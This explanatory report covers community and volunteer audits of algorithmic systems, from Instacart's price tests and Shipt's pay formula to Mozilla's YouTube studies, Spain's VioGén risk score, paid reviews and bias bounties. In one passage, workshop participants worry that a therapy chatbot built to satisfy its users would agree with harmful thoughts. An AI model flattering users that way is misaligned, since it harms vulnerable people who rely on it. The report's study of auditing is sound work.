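The most widely quoted result, that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, is the weakest. Groundwork Collaborative took Instacart's estimate of what such a household spends on groceries, $17,424 a year, and applied the 7% variation. That figure is roughly the gap between a family that always gets the highest prices and one that always gets the lowest. If the groups were random and temporary, as Instacart says, few families would get the highest prices all year. Instacart called the claim "flat out wrong" and objected that it was a year-long projection from short tests.

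Instacart said the tests were short, randomised experiments that ten retail partners, all of which already charged more online than in their shops, had been running to learn how sensitive customers were to price. Target, a separate case, said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it took Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

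On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the findings came out, Instacart ended all item price tests. It promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different branches, and Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that retailers and food brands can still test discounts on different customers. A repeat audit would therefore have to record every discount as well as the listed price.

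### Random tests or personal prices?

A set of screenshots can show that a shop charges customers different prices without showing why. The shop may have assigned customers to price groups at random, without knowing anything about them, or it may have predicted who would put up with a higher price, which many people would consider worse.

The Instacart evidence fits random pricing better than pricing targeted at particular shoppers. The researchers compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and how often people used the app, then analyzed several of these factors together. The differences were small and not statistically significant. In one of the five tests, participants in the same conference room saw different prices, so their location could not have been the cause.

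This doesn't rule out personal targeting. The tests averaged fewer than 40 usable submissions each, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect. The researchers did not collect shopping history in the Safeway tests, and nobody outside Instacart knows what else its systems hold about each customer. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation by two of the investigators, points out that the company's patents mention purchase history, household size and income. Instacart replied that the patents used broad language to keep its options open. The patents can show what Instacart has considered doing, but not how it set prices in September.

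A second round with the same people would have been a better test. If each store separately assigned people to groups at random, someone who got the highest prices at one store should be no more likely than anyone else to get them at the next. If the same people kept getting high prices, targeting would be a more plausible explanation. Most volunteers took part in only one session, so the data aren't enough to distinguish random assignment from targeting.

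The role of AI is also easy to exaggerate, because the volunteers could see only the prices, not which decisions a model made. In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments, and advertised it with the words "Optimize your pricing with AI". Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that AI-powered pricing algorithms helped to identify the product categories where customers were more sensitive to price. AI therefore probably helped to design the tests or interpret their results, but assigning shoppers to groups at random doesn't require it.

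Regulators can ask for the records that would answer these questions. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the inputs and tools they use to set prices and, in some cases, gig workers' pay. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond. The FTC issued the orders as part of a market study, without accusing any company of breaking the law.

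### The Shipt pay calculator

Workers have used the same approach to examine pay. Shipt, a delivery company owned by Target, used to pay its shoppers $5 an order plus 7.5% of the order's value, which anyone could check with a calculator. In 2020 it was replacing this with an unpublished formula that it said would reflect the effort an order took. Some workers thought they were earning less. But orders vary, so a worker whose pay fell one week couldn't tell whether the formula or that week's orders had caused the drop.

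Willy Solis, a Shipt worker in Texas, began collecting other workers' pay records. Dana Calacci, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a tool to process them, with help from Coworker.org, an organisation that supports workers' campaigns. Workers texted screenshots of their pay to the tool, which read the figures and sent each worker a summary comparing their new pay with what they would have earned under the old formula.

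The comparison was unusually well matched because both payments were for the same order, so the time of day, the neighbourhood and the size of the shop were identical. More than a hundred workers contributed over 5,000 records, and about 40% of the workers were earning less under the new formula.

Shipt disputed the result and maintained that its new formula matched pay more closely to effort. Its claim is partly compatible with the result, because a formula that moved money from large, quick orders to small, slow ones would pay some workers less and others more, which is roughly what the records showed. The calculator measured pay per order, so it could not show whether workers who earned less per order also earned less per hour.

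Contributors heard about the project through workers' networks during a pay dispute. People who suspected a cut had more reason to send their records, so the 40% may be too high for Shipt's workforce as a whole. But each worker's own summary did not depend on who else took part, and it was useful even to workers who were not interested in the average.

This was a worker-led project with a technical partner, by the four questions used earlier to classify audits. Workers raised the concern, gathered the evidence and had a practical use for the answer. The Instacart investigation was user-engaged, since the organisers chose the question, wrote the shopping list and owned the findings.

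### Mozilla's studies of YouTube

Recommendations are harder to compare across people than groceries, because there is no standard basket. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, handled this problem differently in each of two YouTube studies. Both studies are years old, and YouTube may have changed its recommendation system since.

For the first study, published in 2021, more than 37,000 people installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let them report any YouTube video they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. The rate of regrets was 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language, which suggested that YouTube policed its recommendations less well in other languages.

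The volunteers decided what counted as a regret, so the reports covered everything from medical misinformation to videos that were merely annoying. Research assistants who reviewed a sample judged that only about 12% of the videos should not have been on YouTube, or should not have been recommended, under YouTube's own guidelines. Part of the language gap may also be due to differences between volunteers in Brazil and the United States that were unrelated to YouTube. The gap was a good reason to investigate moderation in other languages, but it did not measure how much worse the moderation was.

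The second study, published in 2022, avoided much of this problem by running an experiment on the volunteers' own accounts. Mozilla wanted to know whether YouTube's controls for rejecting unwanted videos worked. Its extension added a button to stop a recommendation and randomly assigned each person to a group. Pressing the button triggered one of YouTube's controls, depending on the group, or sent YouTube nothing if the person was in the comparison group. The 22,722 participants donated records of more than 500 million recommendations. Research assistants judged whether pairs of videos were similar, and Mozilla used a model trained on their judgements to identify later recommendations that resembled a rejected video.

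Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. The "dislike" button prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%.

Random assignment made this study much stronger than the first. The volunteers were still unusual people, and all used YouTube in a desktop browser rather than on a phone. But the groups were unusual in the same way, so the difference between them was due to the controls. YouTube objected to the measure of success, saying that its controls do not filter out whole topics, because doing so could create echo chambers. On that view, it is not a fault if someone rejects one video about a war and is then offered another. Mozilla's figures show what the controls did, but they cannot settle this disagreement about what a button marked "not interested" should do.

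### Survivors and the VioGén risk score

Auditors cannot ask volunteers to restage a report of domestic violence, as they can a shopping trip or the press of a button. VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry launched in 2007, scores the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. The score helps determine how much police protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes VioGén as a statistical tool rather than a machine-learning one. A police officer marks 35 indicators, such as death threats, as present or absent, and the system adds up their weights. At the time of the audit, it placed each case in one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". Officers could raise the level but not lower it, and according to an earlier study they left it unchanged 95% of the time.

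Eticas, a Spanish auditing organisation, had offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit. The ministry never accepted, so Eticas combined public homicide records with interviews with survivors from the Ana Bella Foundation's network.

An interviewer experienced in work on gender violence spoke by telephone to 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021. Eticas also surveyed seven lawyers and interviewed two representatives of the foundation. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Police usually ask the questions when a woman files her complaint, which may be straight after an attack. One interviewee had an anxiety attack partway through the questions and went to hospital. About 35% of the women had never learned their score, and one woman thought VioGén calculated the distance in a restraining order.

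The interviews also revealed a failure that no analysis of the scores could have detected. One migrant woman said the first police officers she approached refused to take her complaint and told her to go back to her own country. She travelled to another city to report the violence, and there VioGén rated her risk as high. If she had given up after the first attempt, the system would have had no record of her.

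According to the statistics, between 2009 and 2019, in the parts of Spain that use VioGén, partners or former partners killed 347 women who had not reported them to the police and 126 who had. The 347 had no score, so a more accurate questionnaire could not have helped them. AIthropology Lab's *Who bears the burden of proof* (2026) gives a similar proportion for this year. By late November, partners or former partners had killed 47 women, and in 34 of those cases there was no record of an earlier report.

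For the 126 women who had reported, Eticas checked whether they had received a protection order, and compared different groups.

| Women killed after reporting | Number | Had a protection order | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 126 | 55 | 44% |
| With children | 100 | 48 | 48% |
| Without children | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| Spanish nationals | 80 | 34 | 43% |
| Foreign nationals | 46 | 21 | 46% |
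| Aged 54 or under | 111 | 50 | 45% |
| Aged 55 or over | 14 | 5 | 36% |

The data are too weak to support Eticas's conclusion that VioGén had systematically given lower risk scores to women without children. The public record contained no VioGén scores, so Eticas treated the absence of a protection order as a sign that the system had underrated the danger. But judges grant those orders, and they could have refused one to a woman with a high score or granted one to a woman with a low score. The group without children was also very small. If having children made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the groups more than one time in ten. Eticas also compared several characteristics, which made it more likely that at least one would show a wide gap by chance.

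The two halves of the audit also cover different periods. The interviewees went through VioGén in 2019 or later, while most of the killings happened before March 2019, when the ministry added a scale designed to predict homicide. The interviews therefore can't explain the pattern in the killings.

Without the ministry's data, the auditors could not find out what scores the murdered women had received, or how many women with the same scores had survived. They also could not tell how often VioGén gave a high score to someone who was never attacked again. Answering these questions would require the scores and outcomes of everyone in the system, which held more than 670,000 cases by January 2022. Eticas acknowledged that its small sample did not represent all survivors. The interviews are still the stronger half of the audit, because they showed how answers came to be recorded on the form.

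The ministry has since changed the system. VioGén 2, introduced in January 2025, has new indicators and better-calibrated algorithms, according to an official quoted by Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). El Periódico de Ceuta reported that the new protocol also drops the "unappreciated" level. The audit had criticised that level, which covered about 45% of active cases in 2021, but this does not show that the audit caused the change. This month, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported that the ministry is preparing more risk factors after studying dozens of killings and attempted killings.

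Outsiders still can't check whether the new version is more accurate. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues argue that combined VioGén data could show whether the system works worse for particular groups, but that researchers outside the ministry can't get enough of it. In November, Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to disclose technical incidents in both versions (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). A list of these incidents would show when the software stopped working, but not whether its scores were right.

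### Privacy, platform rules and unusual volunteers

Pooling records creates a new collection of sensitive information. A grocery screenshot may reveal an address, and a viewing history can suggest someone's religion or health. A leaked location could be fatal for a survivor of violence. Eticas recorded only audio, removed the names of people and places, and told the women they could skip any question or withdraw at any time.

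Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend getting written consent that explains what the auditor will collect, and where and for how long the auditor will store it. They also suggest replacing birth dates with ages, grouping figures into ranges, and giving the original data only to people who apply for it. They advise against listing the highest and lowest values, which could identify a volunteer. That advice is harder to follow in this kind of audit, because one of those values may belong to the person the system treated worst. An auditor could publish the difference between the two values and leave out everything else about the people they belong to.

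Operators can cite privacy to stop an audit. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political advertisements from volunteers' screens. The company said the tool broke its terms and endangered users' privacy, while the researchers said they collected only what volunteers had agreed to share. An extension can gather millions of records, as Mozilla's did, but the auditor needs the operator to tolerate it unless the law protects the research. Taking screenshots by hand is slower and produces more errors, and the Instacart investigation lost more than half of its submissions to such errors. But screenshots are harder for an operator to block because the volunteer is simply using the app. Where the law gives people a right to copies of their own data, they can also request the records directly.

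The people who volunteer for these audits are rarely typical users. The Instacart researchers recruited mainly among active members of Consumer Reports, and participants had to manage a video call, an app and a set of screenshots at once. Consumer Reports told members in an invitation to one session that AI tools could let companies charge them different prices based on what they seemed willing to pay. This may have attracted people who already distrusted Instacart, but their distrust could not change the prices the app showed them.

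How much an unusual sample matters depends partly on how the system works. If Instacart assigned prices at random, as it says, Consumer Reports members were as likely as other customers at those stores to be put in each price group. The share of volunteers in each group should then be close to the share of all customers, allowing for the small sample. If Instacart used personal data, the volunteers might have received better or worse prices than the average customer, and the audit's shares could be well off. Instacart's defence against the charge of personal pricing therefore makes it harder for the company to dismiss the volunteers as unrepresentative.

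## Paid community impact reviews and the limits of participation

Many of the audits described so far happened because somebody affected by a system had the time and determination to start one. An operator or a public body can instead commission a review and pay affected people to assess the system's effects on them. "Community impact review" here means a review of this kind, but the term has no settled meaning and there is no standard for what such a review must contain.

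The closest published procedure to a paid community impact review is Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), written mainly for city staff who are considering an AI system. It is meant to bring out people's concerns, preferably before launch, not to measure the system's effects. Unlike a community impact review, a bias bounty pays only for findings, and a community-led audit may pay nobody.

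### The steps of a sound review

The toolkit came out of 18 months of pilots and covers the process from outreach to a public report. The Eticas Foundation's community-led audits have nine steps, from choosing a system to making recommendations. A paid review can borrow from both but should also require a reply from the operator and a retest. The review would then have eight steps: scope, recruitment, training, testing, joint judgement, publication, reply and retest.

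Suppose the benefits office commissions such a review of its chatbot, which gave wrong answers about irregular earnings. The office and the claimants' groups first agree on the scope, including which version the reviewers will test and which decisions their findings could still change. If the office has already signed a five-year contract for the chatbot, the reviewers should know that before they start. The agreement also sets the budget, the right to publish and a deadline for the office's reply. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise matching the scope to what the community plans to do afterwards, since a lawsuit and a campaign may need different evidence.

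The office then recruits through groups that claimants already trust. Data & Society recommends gift cards for participants and an honorarium for each partner organisation, along with interpreters, childcare and an accessible venue. It also recommends holding sessions with every affected group. The claimants' group might know few people who couldn't open the chatbot, so the office should approach a disability organisation too.

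For training, the toolkit provides a 90-minute introduction to AI, with slides in English and Spanish. The benefits reviewers would also practise saving a whole conversation and noting the date. They should write down their own concerns before anyone shows them examples of failures, because examples can narrow what they look for. During testing, they would bring questions from their own lives and repeat any question that gets a bad answer. They would also record good answers, so that the report can include the number of failed attempts out of the total.

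Each reviewer should judge the answers alone before the group judges them together, so that confident speakers don't sway the others. A welfare adviser can say whether an answer contradicted the benefit rules, but claimants know better how following it would have harmed them. If they disagree about how serious a failure is, the report should give both views.

Data & Society recommends posting the report publicly and taking it back to the communities that contributed. The office should be able to correct facts and protect personal information, but not to delete findings. Its reply should accept or reject each finding, with reasons and a date for any repair. Some months later, the reviewers should test the new version, again for pay. They should keep some test questions secret until then, because developers can fix the published examples without fixing the underlying fault.

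It is very hard to find a public account of a commissioned review that includes its budget, payments to reviewers, findings and the operator's reply. The toolkit lists what to pay for without suggesting amounts, and Galdon-Clavell and colleagues explain what trusted groups contributed to three audits but not what anyone was paid. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* has run pilots, including community red-teaming of a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 AI projects with a documented role for affected people or front-line staff. Even these records often lacked the partners' identities, the project's end date or confirmation from another source. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, so good accounts in other languages may exist.

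Di Campli San Vito (2025) describes a project on auditing by non-experts that may provide more evidence. Seven academic institutions, led by the University of Glasgow, began the planned 47-month project in May 2024. Nobody can yet say what a review typically costs per failure found.

### Do affected people find more?

The case for paying community reviewers rests on four premises: affected people find failures others miss, finding them is skilled labour, unpaid work excludes the people with the least time, and payment sustains repeated reviews.

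Simple arithmetic supports the first premise when a failure is concentrated in one group. If each attempt has probability *p* of revealing a failure, and the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts reveal it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a group makes up 5% of users, and the system fails 10% of the time for members of that group and never for anyone else. A randomly chosen user then has a 0.5% chance (0.05 × 0.10) of encountering the failure in one try.

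| Testers, with one try each | Probability per try | Probability that somebody finds the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 drawn from all users | 0.5% | 39% |
| 20 drawn from the group | 10% | 88% |
| 420 drawn from all users | 0.5% | 88% |

An organiser would need about 420 general testers to match 20 from the group, so it could pay each group member 21 times as much as a general tester and spend the same total.

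The result depends on choosing the right group. If the failure affects some other 5% of users, the 20 testers will never find it, while the 100 general testers still have a 39% chance. If a failure affects everybody 1% of the time, the 100 testers have a 63% chance of finding it and the 20 have an 18% chance. Testers must also recognise the failure. If members of the affected group notice only half of the bad answers, their chance of finding the failure falls from 88% to 64%. An organiser that doesn't know where a system fails should therefore recruit from several groups and keep some general testers.

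The calculation also supports recruiting affected people, paid or unpaid. It supports paying them only if too few would take part without pay.

There is little direct evidence that affected people find more problems. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at the AI conference EurIPS 2025, where 16 queer attendees examined four kinds of AI system. One group considered a therapy chatbot for queer young people, trained on transcripts of real sessions. They pointed out that clinical writing has historically treated queer identities as illnesses, and that a model could learn to do the same. They also worried that a chatbot built to satisfy its users would agree with harmful thoughts that a therapist would challenge.

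The concerns are reasonable, but the participants had 30 minutes and a written description of each kind of system, with no product to test. Pranav and colleagues say they can't show that their method finds harms that technical audits miss, because nobody ran a technical audit of the same systems for comparison. The shared worksheet may also explain why the four groups reached similar conclusions. The STAR study is better evidence, though it examined how people judge harmful answers rather than how well they find them.

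### Skill, time and repeated reviews

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that people already work for AI systems without noticing or being paid, for instance when they label pictures to prove to a website that they are human. They want companies to ask these people for consent and offer them compensation. A review takes much more work than labeling a few pictures. StammerTalk's volunteers, for example, had to train the annotators who transcribed their recordings. Audit practitioners quoted in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) also called for fair pay.

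A review takes hours of organised work, for which an operator would expect to pay a consultant. This answers the objection that people give companies useful feedback for free all the time, since a complaint takes only a minute. This premise is the easiest to defend, but it shows only that payment is fair, because an unpaid review could be just as accurate.

The third premise, about who has time, would be a reason to expect payment to improve results. *MonitrLLM* warns that when contributing takes a lot of effort, those who contribute tend to have particular motivations, which bias the data. Effort is also a barrier for organisations. Hamna and colleagues kept their interviews with Indian health groups short because such groups often lack the resources for intensive work on AI evaluation.

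A survey of people who stutter seems to suggest the opposite. *Govern with, Not For* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 83 people in China and 66 in the United States what would affect their willingness to share recordings of their speech. Compensation ranked last of four factors in both countries, with an average importance of 3.4 out of 5 in China and 2.7 in the United States. Knowing who would have access to the recordings averaged about 4.3 in both.

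These answers don't show that payment is unnecessary. The researchers recruited through stuttering organisations, whose members were probably more willing than most to help the cause, and they paid everyone who completed the survey. People who couldn't spare the time would not have answered it. The question was also about sharing a recording, which takes less time than a review. The survey is better evidence that money can't make up for secrecy about what happens to people's data. None of these projects compared the people who came forward with and without pay, so the third premise remains likely but untested.

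The fourth premise has the least evidence. StammerTalk's volunteers kept recording for 11 months without a formal budget, so payment isn't always necessary for sustained work. Payment isn't sufficient either, because a single fee covers only one review. Sloane and colleagues observe that companies may pay for consultation early in a product's development, then expect the product to spread to new places without paying for more. New groups then start using the product just as the money for consulting them runs out. Repeated reviews need a continuing budget, which the operator or a funder would have to commit in advance.

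### What projects actually pay

Published rewards range from a few cents to thousands of dollars, for very different kinds of work. The charity STAMMA's *Company seeks stammering samples to train AI* advertised a reward from AImpower, the non-profit that worked with StammerTalk. AImpower was collecting English recordings to improve speech recognition, which is data collection rather than an audit.

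| Project | What people did | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samiksha, India | Wrote or adapted a health question | Rs 10 each (about 12 US cents) |
| Samiksha, India | Rated a chatbot's answers | Rs 20 per task (about 23 US cents) |
| MonitrLLM pilot, United States | Reported on ChatGPT conversations for two weeks | A raffle of six $50 gift cards among 26 students |
| AImpower recordings | Talked and read voice commands for an hour | £35 |
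| Interviews with stuttering advocates | Talked for 60 to 90 minutes | $50 |
| Twitter's 2021 bias bounty | Demonstrated harm in the cropping tool | Up to $3,500 for a prize-winning entry |

The Samiksha rates look very low beside the others, but wages and prices are also lower in India, and hourly pay depends on how long each task took. Someone who took five minutes per rating would have earned Rs 240 an hour. The payments were also a small part of what such a project costs. At Rs 10 each, the 810 original questions cost Rs 8,100, or less than $100, excluding staff, software and interviews.

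MonitrLLM's raffle was worth $11.54 per student on average, but if nobody won twice, 20 of the 26 received nothing. The raffle was a cheap way to thank students for a light task, but it would be a poor way to pay people who had to give up a shift to take part.

AImpower's rate gives a rough idea of what the benefits-office review might cost. Twenty reviewers who each gave eight hours, including the retest, would receive £5,600 at £35 an hour. The office would also have to pay for the partner organisations, the welfare adviser, interpreters, childcare and a coordinator, which together could easily cost more than the reviewers.

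How a project pays participants also affects what it finds. A fee per task encourages people to work quickly, while a prize encourages them to look for whatever the judges reward, such as the single-prompt failures that earned extra points in Singapore's 2024 challenge. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems* describes plans to explore rewards for users who creatively "break" AI systems, modelled on the bounties companies pay for security flaws. Such rewards could turn ordinary users into red-teamers and make their evidence less distinctive.

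*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes "participation credits", which would link payment to lasting value, such as detecting a fault that an update has brought back. The credits could keep people involved after the first review. But a scheme that rewards detection might pay nothing for the useful work of carefully confirming that a repair still works. The paper warns that compensation can lead to coercion, gaming and inequity. For most reviews, an hourly rate is the safest choice because reviewers earn the same whether or not they find a failure.

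### Who takes part, and whom they can speak for

Payment widens the pool of reviewers but doesn't make them typical of the community. People still decide whether to answer the invitation, and those with a grievance or a strong interest in technology have more reason to reply.

Dropouts can distort the results further. Suppose the chatbot fails six of 20 reviewers, or 30%. If four of those six give up in frustration before the retest, and the chatbot again fails only the other two, the failure rate among the 16 who stay is 12.5%. The chatbot would appear to have improved although it had not changed. An organiser should find out why people left and compare results only for reviewers who took part both times.

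Reviewers who stay for years create different problems. They learn which phrasing works with a chatbot, so they stop making newcomers' mistakes. They may also come to depend on the income and soften their criticism to keep it. Replacing part of the panel for each review would help with the first problem. An independent body could reduce the second by choosing the reviewers and paying them in full before the operator sees the findings. The operator may still decide whether to fund another review, so some dependence will remain.

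Even a well-chosen panel is too small to speak for a whole community. In the stuttering survey, Chinese respondents rated the acceptability of using their recordings in commercial products at 4.3 out of 5, while Americans rated it at 3.2. A panel from either country would have misrepresented the other. Members of a small group can also see both sides of a question. The participants who criticised the therapy chatbot acknowledged that its benefits might outweigh its harms for a young person with no safe way to see a therapist.

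*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that projects often used proxies, including other people and algorithms, instead of the people concerned. A proxy can suggest what to test but may have the same blind spots as an outsider.

Whether a small group of reviewers is enough depends on the claim being made. Twenty reviewers can prove that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not how often it does or what most claimants want. A report that keeps these claims separate can be useful even if its reviewers don't represent everyone affected.

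### Queer in AI's critique of bounties

The most detailed criticism of paying for findings comes from Queer in AI, an organisation of queer researchers. Some of its members entered Twitter's bias bounty in 2021 and were disappointed that the scoring rules missed common harms to queer people. They then held two three-hour workshops at a 2022 conference, where nine teams criticised and redesigned the bounty format. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

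Participants objected that the company running a bounty also decides what counts as harm. If its scoring depends on how many people a failure affects, even severe harms to small groups will score low. An organiser could address this by scoring severity separately and letting the affected community write the rules for it. Participants also noted that bounties favour people with technical skills. Training, simpler tools and pairing community members with engineers would help.

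Privacy is harder to protect, because someone who reports how a system treated them as a gay or transgender person may reveal that identity to the company, or to the public if the report is published. Anonymous reports reduce this danger but make it harder for a judge to ask questions or check the evidence. A trusted organisation could hold the names and pass on only the findings. One team suggested that local youth centres look after the data, and that tech companies "may provide tooling, not governance".

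A bounty also assumes that the system should exist. One team asked, "should an algorithmic / AI system even be used?", but a contest that pays for faults has no prize for an argument that a company should not automate hiring at all. Defenders of bounties can fairly reply that this decision belongs in a separate procedure, but that reply works only if such a procedure exists. A community impact review can include the question if the operator is willing to consider the answer.

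Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties can't audit AI systems effectively unless communities own them, which is more than their evidence supports. Six of the nine teams discussed the risks of taking part, but only three discussed how to run a bounty and stressed community leadership. All the participants were attending an academic conference and had technical knowledge that many queer users lack. Despite its faults, Twitter's own bounty led participants to find further biases in the cropping tool. One of the teams also praised bounties for opening the search for bias to more people.

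If a community ran its own bounty, the company would no longer control the rules, but it would still control the system. The community would still need access, prize money and some way to get faults fixed. Participants saw this difficulty, and one team asked whether a community-owned bounty would simply reproduce the same power structures.

### Participation for show

An operator can also pay people for their views, ignore those views, and then advertise the consultation. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, the last of which involves long partnerships that benefit both sides. They consider consultation especially open to abuse because it is short and the organiser has no commitment to the participants afterwards. They give the example of cities that require public workshops before approving a building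 project, which can turn the workshops into a performance.

Research on AI projects suggests the worry is justified. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* found that most participatory projects consulted people about particular details instead of letting them make key decisions. According to *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), outsiders mostly tested prototypes or a product's usability. By that stage, the developer has usually decided what the product is for.

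Mushkani's catalogue is more hopeful. In the projects it covers, people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it. But it includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which excludes most ordinary product tests. The two findings are compatible if real influence is possible but uncommon. The catalogue also relies on public documents, and organisers have little reason to publicise a consultation they ignored.

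Consultation can be useful even when the operator keeps the final decision. A claimant who points out that the chatbot asks for the wrong month's pay helps others if the office corrects it. Operators abuse consultation when they present advice as consent. Reviewers can guard against this by listing at the start which decisions are still open and checking at the end which of them changed. They should also keep the right to say publicly that the operator rejected their findings, and to refuse the use of their names in its publicity.

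Paying community reviewers shows that the operator values their time, but even a company that pays generously may never intend to use their report. Some countries' laws also require operators to consult people in certain cases, which can ensure that a meeting takes place but not that it has any effect.

### The distress of looking for harm

Reviewers may have to read or hear insults aimed at people like themselves. One Queer in AI team called this "exposure harm" and pointed out that a bounty requires people to go through a bad experience to report it. At the EurIPS workshop, the group that considered data labelling worried that queer workers who classify hateful messages all day would face concentrated abuse on top of the stigma they already live with, and that individually minor messages could add up to cause anxiety or depression. The participants did not measure these harms, but their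 concerns fit the stress that South Korean students reported when they tested a model for prejudice against their own universities.

An organiser can reduce the harm by describing the material beforehand, limiting the length of sessions and letting people choose which subjects to avoid. Software can run known abusive prompts, so people need to read only a sample of the answers. But each precaution may reduce the evidence collected. If organisers remove the worst outputs, community members cannot judge them, and screening out applicants who show signs of trauma may exclude some of the people who know most about the harm.

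Payment complicates consent because a person who needs the money may keep reading material that someone better off would refuse to read. An hourly fee that people keep in full if they stop early removes most of this pressure, whereas a prize or a fee per finding adds to it. *WeAudit* adapts a question once asked about online piecework and asks whether we could imagine a form of auditing in which we would want our children and ourselves to take part.

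### Control over contributed data

A review produces recordings, conversations and judgements that may be valuable to the operator and risky for the people who supplied them. AImpower, for example, offered contributors £35 and said it would store their recordings securely and anonymise them, but would also share the audio with other researchers and developers. STAMMA advised applicants to tick only the consent form items they were comfortable with.

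Before their survey, Li and colleagues interviewed eight people with close ties to the stuttering community, most of whom stutter. Several wanted tiered consent, in which a person might allow researchers to use an audio recording but not a video, or keep either out of a public collection. They also wanted controlled access, regular updates on how others were using the recordings, and an easy way to delete them. One interviewee, who manages a speech database, had removed a recording years after someone contributed it. The interviewee also refused a request to use recordings in an art installation, explaining, "That is not why people gave us these recordings."

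Survey respondents shared most of these wishes. On average, those in both countries rated screening of data users, open channels for questions, and easy deletion at about 4 out of 5 or higher. Regular updates averaged 4.2 among Chinese respondents and 3.7 among Americans. Both groups were more comfortable with universities and stuttering charities than with companies or the media.

Small organisations find these promises hard to keep. One group collecting voice recordings for a public library was short of time and used ChatGPT to write most of its release form. The form allowed very broad use, and an organiser later realised that a technology company might want the recordings for something else. A podcaster who recorded people who stutter was personally liable for any legal problem. Two organisers of a Chinese collection spent almost a year working out how to share it with researchers abroad,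 and paid a lot in legal fees. A commissioned review should therefore budget for legal advice and data management as well as reviewers' time.

Even with good lawyers, contributors have limited control over their recordings. Removing names from a recording may not hide the identity of someone with a distinctive voice. If a developer has already trained a model on someone's speech, deleting the original file doesn't remove what the model learned. Contributors therefore need to decide whether to allow training before they hand over the data, and the consent form should list training separately from using the data to check the review's findings.

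These protections can also conflict with the need for evidence others can check. If only the community can see the conversations, an operator can claim that they are incomplete or taken out of context. As a compromise, an independent checker could examine the originals under an agreement that forbids copying and training, while the public report quotes only what contributors have approved. Some communities may still refuse, particularly when the material includes cultural knowledge. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* notes the fear that companies will take Indigenous people's digitised material to train AI and give nothing back. A community with that fear might describe the failure publicly but keep the proof private, accepting that outsiders will find the claim easier to dismiss.

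## What happens after a failure is reported

A community can decide what to publish about a failure, but only the operator can fix the system. Suppose the claimants' group tells the benefits office that its chatbot asks people with irregular hours for the wrong month's pay. The report then has to get through seven steps and can fail at any of them.

| Step | What the office should do | How the report can fail |
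| --- | --- | --- |
| Receipt | Log the report and name a contact | The help desk closes it as a single complaint |
| Reproduction | Get the same answer from the same version | Staff try once, get a correct answer and stop |
| Severity and prevalence | Judge the harm and check a random sample of conversations | Staff count the complaints and find only six |
| Owner | Name someone who must fix the fault | The office blames its supplier, which blames the model's developer |
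| Repair | Correct the question and contact the people it misled | Staff fix only the exact wording in the report |
| Retest | Try new cases, with claimants' help | Staff repeat the examples they have just fixed |
| Reply | Tell the group what changed and why | Nobody answers, and members stop reporting |

An operator can leave most reports unresolved even if no single team performs very badly, because small losses at each step add up. In a hypothetical case where 80% of reports get through each of the seven steps, only about 21% get through all of them.

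### Receiving and reproducing a report

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, cybersecurity bodies and public incident databases, and draws on consultations with 49 experts. The reporting forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, or which one to use for a particular flaw. These researchers look for flaws as part of their work, so ordinary users probably find reporting even harder. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) describes people in Bangladesh whose accounts Facebook had unreasonably restricted. When the official appeals process failed, several of them asked acquaintances who worked at the company for help, which most users could not do.

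Staff who receive a report then try to reproduce the failure. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and where the person was, since laws differ between places. People can use Anthropic's Claude, for example, on its own website or inside another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

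Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. If the chatbot gives the wrong answer one time in ten, an employee who asks five times has a 59% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The employee would need to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. This is another reason for the group to report its failed attempts as a share of the total.

### Why practitioners recruit users

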